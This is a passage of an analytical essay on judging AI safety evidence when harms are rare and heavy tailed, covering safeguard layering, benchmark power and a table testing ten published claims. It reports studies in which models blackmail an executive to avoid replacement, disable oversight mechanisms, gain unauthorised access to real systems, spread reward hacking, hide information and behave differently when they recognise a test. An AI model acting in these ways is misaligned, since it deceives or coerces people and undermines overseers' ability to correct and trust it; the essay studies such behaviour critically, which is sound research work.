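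Grants are also less independent than this example assumes. Suppose all 40 rely on the same theory, which has a 50% chance of being right. If it is right, each grant has a 10% chance of success, and if it is wrong, none can succeed. The average chance per grant is still 5%, but the chance of no success rises from 13% to 51%. A funder of AI safety research that backs 40 versions of one approach is therefore much less diversified than it would be with 40 independent grants.

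Measuring success is harder in AI safety than in energy research, where the committee could estimate how much electricity better refrigerators had saved. A safety grant may succeed by preventing an event that nobody observes, so the funder has to estimate how likely the event was and how much the grant reduced its probability. If one grant provides most of the estimated benefit, an error in either of these estimates can change the conclusion about the whole portfolio.

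### When the extreme outcome is a loss

Hits-based giving works because a funder can lose no more than the grant, while the possible gain has no obvious limit. The same is true of product tests, since a company can drop an idea that does badly. The average idea at Bing was slightly harmful, and the gains came from being able to reject most ideas. Bing also reported that its system limited the risk of the tests themselves by automatically shutting down experiments that severely damaged key measures.

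Greater variation between ideas helps a funder who can keep the winners and drop the rest. With a safeguard, the best possible result is no harm, and the worst may be a catastrophe. The people it is meant to protect do not benefit from more variable harm, because dropping the safeguard after a disaster does not undo the damage.

Research grants can also have this problem. Suppose each of the funder's 40 grants has a 5% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 1% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, perhaps by making a dangerous technology easier to build. On average, each grant does 5 units of net harm. Yet there is a 67% chance that none of the 40 causes this harm, and the record would then usually look like a success for hits-based giving.

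Small tests are also much worse at finding disasters than at finding great successes. At Bing, the heavy tail was in the differences between ideas. An excellent idea helped many users slightly, so its average effect was visible in a small sample, and the noise followed a bell curve because each test averaged over millions of people. With safeguards, the heavy tail may be in the results of a single safeguard, which works a million times and then fails terribly. If so, the noise is heavy tailed, and the argument for many small tests no longer applies.

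The advice on shrinkage can also reverse. If true differences between safeguards are moderate but losses are heavy tailed, a huge measured difference probably reflects a single event, so an evaluator should shrink the most extreme results the most.

Keeping the safeguards that have had no disaster mainly selects for luck. Suppose a regulator tries 100 safeguards in separate places for a year. Half have a 1% annual chance of disaster and half have a 5% chance, but nobody knows which are which. On average, 49.5 of the safer half and 47.5 of the more dangerous half will finish the year without a disaster. The average risk among those safeguards is 2.96% a year, barely below the 3.00% average for the original hundred.

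This is the winner's curse applied to safety. The survivors' observed rate of disaster is zero, but shrinkage raises the estimate almost to the average. After ten years, 40% of the survivors would still be the more dangerous kind.

People whose own losses are limited may also take bad risks. *False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an engineer who earns a bonus for each new feature that passes a noisy test. At a common threshold, a feature with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing, so an engineer who tests 40 of them has a 64% chance that at least one will pass. Paying the engineer a share of each feature's long-run value would discourage such testing if the engineer also shared fully in the losses. But if the engineer's losses are capped, testing harmful features can still be profitable.

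Companies can be in the same position as the engineer. Suppose a company worth $10 billion can earn $500 million by releasing a product that has a 1% chance of doing $1 trillion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $100 million and the release looks profitable. To the company, the release resembles a grant, with a small capped loss and a larger gain, because the public would bear nearly all of the damage.

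### Choosing which ideas to test

Portfolio thinking still helps before anyone relies on a safeguard. A developer can test many ideas cheaply in a laboratory and take only the best ones further. A failure there does no harm beyond the cost of the test, and a much better idea may be worth a great deal.

The winner's curse remains. Suppose a developer tests 20 filters on 100 attacks each, and every filter really blocks 80% of attacks. The best will typically appear to block about 87%. The developer should test the winner again on new attacks and report only the second result. Azevedo and colleagues describe another method, which splits every test at random into two halves and checks how well the gains in one half predict those in the other. This shows how much to shrink the measured gains without assuming a shape for the tail.

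The first round of tests screens ideas, and the second confirms them. Yang, Ham and Jasin (2026), in *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation*, point out that the main danger in screening is discarding a good idea, while confirmation requires a precise estimate. For screening, they divide a fixed number of users among the ideas in proportion to (σ/δ)², where σ is the noise in each observation and δ is the effect size to detect. If two safeguards are equally noisy but one is worthwhile at half the effect size of the other, it should get 80% of the trials and the other 20%.

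This rule gives every worthwhile idea the same chance of detection. A developer who runs many small tests accepts missing modest improvements in order to find a few large ones. A developer looking for a breakthrough should prefer small tests, while one choosing between several similar filters should prefer the rule from Yang and colleagues.

### Layering safeguards

A portfolio of safeguards can also reduce extreme losses if harm occurs only when all of them fail. If two safeguards each miss 1 attack in 100 and their failures are independent, 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both.

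Shared causes quickly destroy this advantage. Suppose that one in ten of each safeguard's failures has a cause that defeats the other as well. The chance that both fail is then

0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108,

or about 1 in 925, more than ten times the risk with independent failures. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness reduces the risk only to about 1 in 1,000. The three meltdowns at Fukushima had a shared cause of this kind. Two filters built from the same language model may likewise miss the same attacks.

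A developer choosing a second safeguard should therefore consider how well it works when the first one fails, which may matter more than its overall success rate. In the example, if the second safeguard missed 5% of attacks independently of the first, the pair would miss 1 in 2,000. That is less than half the miss rate of the pair whose second safeguard misses only 1% of attacks but shares a weakness with the first.

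Finding such a weakness with ordinary tests is slow. In 1,000 random attacks, the pair with the shared cause would have a 34% chance of showing no joint failure. A more efficient test is to collect attacks that have already beaten the first safeguard and try them on the second. Out of 100 such attacks, about 1 would succeed if the failures were independent, and about 11 if they had the shared cause.

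## How many AI safety claims rest on a few extreme cases

A claim about AI safety can depend on a few cases, just as the verdict on American energy research depended on three building projects. A claim is outlier-driven if removing the few most influential observations behind it changes its direction or rough size.

No established figure exists for the share of AI safety claims that rest on a few extreme cases. Calculating one would require reanalysing the data behind a random sample of claims, and developers often publish too little data for that. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. The nearest evidence comes from reviews of how researchers test models and report the results.

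### What the reviews count

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) examines 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only result is the share of cases in which a model passes or fails. Only 36 distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way, for example with an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the researchers' own judgement, use labels from a language model or give no reason.

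A single extreme case has little effect on a pass rate. In a test of 500 prompts, one reply can change the rate by at most 0.2 percentage points, because a rude joke and a working recipe for a nerve agent each count as one failure. Pass rates are therefore less likely to be driven by outliers than estimates of total harm, but they are also a poor guide to total harm.

Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying each failure rate by how common that kind of request is in real use. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku and the WildChat conversations. Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 15.2% of those for sexual content. Self-harm came up in 0.05% of real queries and sexual content in 5.9%. Multiplying gives about one unrefused query in 91,000 for self-harm and one in 111 for sexual content. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content and a higher one for violence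 and extremism than its own formula gives.)

Sexual content then makes up about 85% of the total for the four categories in the example. Comparing two models on this total would mostly compare them on sexual content, which may not be the most harmful category. Weighting by severity as well would help, but it requires the kind of scale that only 14 of the 210 benchmarks justify.

Even a pass rate can depend on very few failures when harm is rare. Kaur calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a halving of the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Power ranged from 15% to 59%. Of the two most widely cited sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench had 23% power and HarmBench had 19%. At a harm rate of 8%, half of the suites had enough power.

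XSTest, which has the lowest power, contributes 250 safe prompts that a model should answer, and SafetyBench, which has the highest, asks multiple-choice questions, so neither tests how often a model gives harmful replies. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight suites as evidence that a model is safe to release. The calculation treats the two models' results as independent, but both models would normally answer the same prompts, so a paired analysis might have more power.

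Kaur also did a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers. Only one result in them included exact counts of both failures and trials, and none included enough information to judge how far the trials depended on one another. A reader who has only a percentage cannot tell whether removing one case would change it.

Independent checks could reveal such problems, but they seem to be uncommon. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) coded ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. The 95% interval for the share of papers that cite one is 0 to 28%. Four papers reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about red-teaming or robustness, where such tests are the subject. Navaie coded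 the papers alone and treats the figures as indicative until a larger study with a second coder is complete.

### From one failure to seventy

The amount of evidence needed depends on the claim. One reproducible case is enough to show that a model can do something harmful.

Estimating how often a model fails takes more cases than showing that it can fail. If a test produces 12 independent failures, the exact 95% confidence interval for the expected number of failures runs from 6.2 to 21, so the tester knows the rate to within a factor of about two.

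Showing that one safeguard is better than another takes even more data. In Kaur's two-sided calculation, detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power takes 4,670 prompts per model. These prompts would produce about 47 failures with the worse safeguard and 23 with the better one, or 70 in total. If failures were a thousand times rarer, the developer would still need about 70 of them, which would take about 4.7 million prompts per model.

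If a model has no failures in 299 prompts, we can reject a failure rate of 1% at the 5% significance level. A benchmark can be large enough to put a useful limit on one model's failure rate but far too small to compare that model with another.

Even a result free of outliers can fail to support a broader claim if researchers measured something different from what they want to know. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that can find errors added to published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that the model can help someone work out why a real experiment failed. The two abilities may overlap, but more trials of the first would not show how much.

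### Anecdotes about scheming

An AI system schemes when it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Researchers who study scheming can easily confuse what a model can do with how often it does it. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Examples like this persuaded many researchers that apes could form new phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted Nim to make the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs of repeated requests for an orange.

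Terrace improved on earlier work by counting all the signs instead of selecting the most impressive ones. Suppose a chimpanzee makes 10,000 two-sign combinations at random, and 1 in 1,000 happens to suit the moment. An observer will have about ten striking examples to report, even though the animal has no grasp of grammar.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute find similar weaknesses in studies of scheming. They criticise the studies for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and using words that imply human thoughts. They also object that researchers have not defined scheming clearly enough.

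In one experiment, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that "nothing else matters". The model then found information suggesting that its developers wanted something different, and sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to pursue its original goal. The model may have been scheming, or it may have followed a forceful instruction too literally. Repeating the same experiment would not separate these explanations, but a control with a milder instruction would help.

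The abstract of that paper states that the models can recognise scheming as a strategy and "readily engage in such behaviours". A few cases can support the first claim, which is about what is possible, but "readily" describes frequency, so the second claim also needs evidence from a suitable range of situations.

A reasonable defence of this research is that it often aims only to show what is possible. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Anthropic presented this as a warning about future risks and reported no evidence of such behaviour in real use.

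The artificial scenario is not a serious weakness for that purpose, but it means that 96% can't be treated as a general rate of blackmail. In a further experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed 55% of the time when it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it said it was in a test, so the rate can vary greatly even within one scenario.

Summerfield and colleagues accept that releasing early findings can be useful, and they argue that the risk of scheming is a reason to study it more rigorously. Their criticism is strongest where researchers use a striking case to make a claim about models' general goals.

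*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a later study by OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, is better suited to a comparative claim because it measured covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, before and after training meant to prevent them. Across 26 evaluations, the rate of such actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. The researchers also found that models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested, which may explain part of the fall.

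### Removing the most influential observations

An analyst could check whether a result depends on a few observations by removing every possible small group in turn. This is rarely practical, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 observations from 1,000. Broderick, Giordano and Meager introduced a shortcut in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020).

Their method gives every observation a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the estimate would change if that weight changed slightly. This rate is the observation's influence. For an average, the influence of observation i is

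ψᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄)/n,

where x̄ is the average of all n observations. Removing an observation lowers the estimate by roughly its influence. To reverse a positive estimate, the analyst ranks the observations by influence and adds up the largest until their sum exceeds the estimate. The analyst then removes those observations and repeats the original calculation to check that the result really does reverse.

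Suppose a developer replays 200 conversations with an old safeguard and a new one, and scores the harm in each. The two safeguards allow the same amount of harm in 150 conversations. The new one allows 1 unit less in 19 conversations and 1 unit more in 30. In the last conversation, the old safeguard allows 40 units of harm and the new one allows none.

The new safeguard prevents 19 − 30 + 40 = 29 units of harm in total, or 0.145 per conversation. The influence of the last conversation is

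(40 − 0.145)/200 ≈ 0.199,

which is more than the whole estimate. Without that conversation, the new safeguard does 11 units more harm than the old one over the other 199. The claim that it is better therefore depends on one conversation in 200.

Broderick, Giordano and Meager found equally fragile results in published economics. In a study of small loans in Mexico that covered about 16,500 households, removing one household changed the sign of the estimated effect on business profits. The original estimate was not statistically significant, but its sign might still have influenced a reader combining several studies.

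A fragile result may still be correct. If the old safeguard would allow the 40-unit failure again, that conversation is the most important one in the test. The developer should keep it in the final analysis, replay it many times with both safeguards to see whether the difference is repeatable, and try similar conversations.

With very heavy tails, fragility is almost unavoidable. When α is 0.5, the total is on average only about twice the largest loss, no matter how many losses there are. A comparison of totals will therefore often depend on one or two events, as the nuclear comparison depended on Fukushima.

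The test can also flag results that have no outliers. Suppose the differences between two safeguards follow a bell curve with an average of only 0.025 standard deviations. With 40,000 observations, that average is five standard errors from zero. Yet removing the most favourable 1% of observations lowers it by about 0.027 standard deviations and reverses its sign. The result is fragile because the effect is small, so calling it outlier-driven would be misleading.

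If a model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, removing 0.1% of the prompts can eliminate every failure. A rule that rejects any result that depends on a fixed percentage of the data would therefore reject every estimate of harm rarer than that percentage. It makes more sense to count how many independent cases must be removed to change the conclusion.

### Ten claims put to the test

A strict version of the test removes one independent case. A claim counts as outlier-driven if removing that case reverses the claim or changes its size more than twofold. Results that probably share a cause count as one case. For example, a hundred runs of the blackmail scenario are one case because a flaw in the scenario would affect all of them.

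Recent incidents show why the choice of case matters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The same outside partner had built all four tests.

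Anthropic found three of the incidents in about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. It later found a fourth in a set it had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is about 1 in 120 million, which is lower mainly because Claude had little opportunity to do the same thing in most of the extra transcripts. The incidents prove that the behaviour is possible, but neither figure is a good estimate of how often Claude would do it given the opportunity.

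In the autumn of 2026, Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its behaviour in training will affect later models. A few clear examples are enough to support that claim.

Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* claims that AI agents learn to cheat from one another. In 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid tested about 20,000 agents based on six models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. To close that gap, an analyst would have to remove 43% of the agents with a cheating neighbour, all of them cheaters. Agents in the same network are not independent, but the experiments and models are varied enough that one odd case is unlikely to explain the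 result.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, compares two successive models. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and judged that in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. To bring the newer model down to 35%, an analyst would have to remove 12% of its transcripts, all from that 43%.

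The increase therefore does not depend on a few transcripts. But as cheema points out, Anthropic says little about whether awareness of being tested makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. If the newer model scored better than the older one on the same audit, part of the improvement could come from its recognising the test more often.

The table applies the strict test to these claims and to others from earlier cases.

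| Claim | What it asserts | Independent cases | Events | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model may blackmail someone to avoid replacement (*Agentic Misalignment*) | It can happen | 1 scenario for the 96% figure | 96% of runs | Supported, but 96% is not a general rate |
| GLM-5.3 reasons about the effects of its training (Apollo) | It can happen | 1 model | Occasional | Supported as a possibility |
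| Claude gained access to outside systems (Anthropic) | It can happen | 1 testing partner | 4 incidents | Supported, but outlier-driven if read as a rate |
| Claude 2 gave a harmful reply on 1.2% of prompts (Kaur) | A rate | 328 prompts | 4 failures | Not outlier-driven, but imprecise |
| Training cut covert actions from 13% to 0.4% (OpenAI and Apollo) | An improvement | 26 evaluations | Average rates | Direction not outlier-driven |
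| Agents learn to cheat from one another (Vaid) | A difference | 17 experiments | 44% against 2% | Probably not outlier-driven |
| Safeguards improved about 40-fold between generations (UK government) | An improvement | 2 tests | 2 successful attacks | Outlier-driven |
| Replayed conversations predict changes better than reused prompts (OpenAI) | An improvement | 13 changes | 5 disagreements | Direction not outlier-driven, but weak evidence |
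| Llama fails on more requests than Qwen after 10,000 answers (Angell and colleagues) | A difference | 313 requests | About 32 more requests | Not outlier-driven |
| Mythos 5.2 acts on test awareness more than Mythos 5.1 (cheema) | A difference | Audit transcripts | 43% against 35% | Not outlier-driven if transcripts are independent |

The averages alone show that the fall in covert actions does not depend on any single evaluation. If all 26 evaluations count equally, their rates add up to 338 percentage points before training and 10.4 after it. Each evaluation can contribute at most 100 points to this fall, so removing the most favourable one would still leave an average fall of at least 9.1 points. Reversing the result would require removing at least four evaluations.

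The improvement is less certain as a ratio than as a difference in percentage points, because the ratio divides by a number close to zero. The remaining 0.4% could come mostly from one evaluation, and removing that evaluation would make a 30-fold improvement look far larger.

The result for the replayed conversations depends on which cases are included. The three disagreements about extremist content may have a common explanation. Without them, the replay method scores 9 out of 10 instead of 12 out of 13, and the other method scores 7 out of 10 instead of 7 out of 13. The replay method's lead nearly halves, from 38 to 20 percentage points.

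Removing one of Claude 2's four failures would lower its failure rate from 1.22% to 0.92%, a modest change compared with the width of the exact interval. An estimate that passes this removal test can still be imprecise. Zhou's difference in tail shape almost vanished in a larger sample, which shows that ordinary sampling error can mislead even when no single case dominates.

Of the ten claims, only the claim of a 40-fold improvement is outlier-driven as originally stated. The ten claims were hand-picked, so they don't give a rate for the whole field. Most of them come with enough numbers to analyse, and claims without numbers may well be weaker.

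A developer should not ignore a claim just because it depends on a few cases. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026. A handful of serious incidents can justify such a precaution even if nobody can estimate how common they are.

### When a company concludes that risk is low

Claims of low risk usually combine many kinds of evidence, so the equivalent test is to remove one argument instead of one observation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight main claims. These include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

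Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. But they described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

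METR's agreement therefore depends heavily on one argument. That argument will weaken as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same.

A few examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report also led METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version cannot judge whether those examples were typical. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions.

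In an earlier report, from February, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to conclude that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about this because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way they were framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

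A small survey would have had limited value even without those faults. If none of 15 respondents says yes to a question, the exact form of the rule of three gives an upper bound of 18% on the share of the wider group who would say yes. A larger sample would narrow that range but would not show whether employees can judge the risk accurately, which was another of METR's concerns.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Anthropic's original argument depended on the survey, but the later evidence supports the conclusion without it.

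By August, the margin had narrowed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

One overlooked fault can also change a risk rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a technology blog, reports that Anthropic raised its rating for known kinds of chemical and biological risk after disclosing an eleven-month gap in a safety classifier. Earlier confidence in the classifier had depended on the assumption that it was working, which successful tests elsewhere could not confirm.

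In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic says that it calls a model safer than its predecessor when the model scores better on a set of evaluations, and that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". It also says a safety evaluation should measure severity, which most of the 210 benchmarks leave out.

Kaur proposes a more detailed reporting template in which developers would publish, for each kind of harm, the exact numbers of failures and trials, what counts as one trial, how many replies they sampled per prompt and how strongly failures are correlated across related prompts. Publishing the results for each scenario as well would let outsiders run the removal test. For the training against covert actions, that would mean publishing only 26 pairs of rates.
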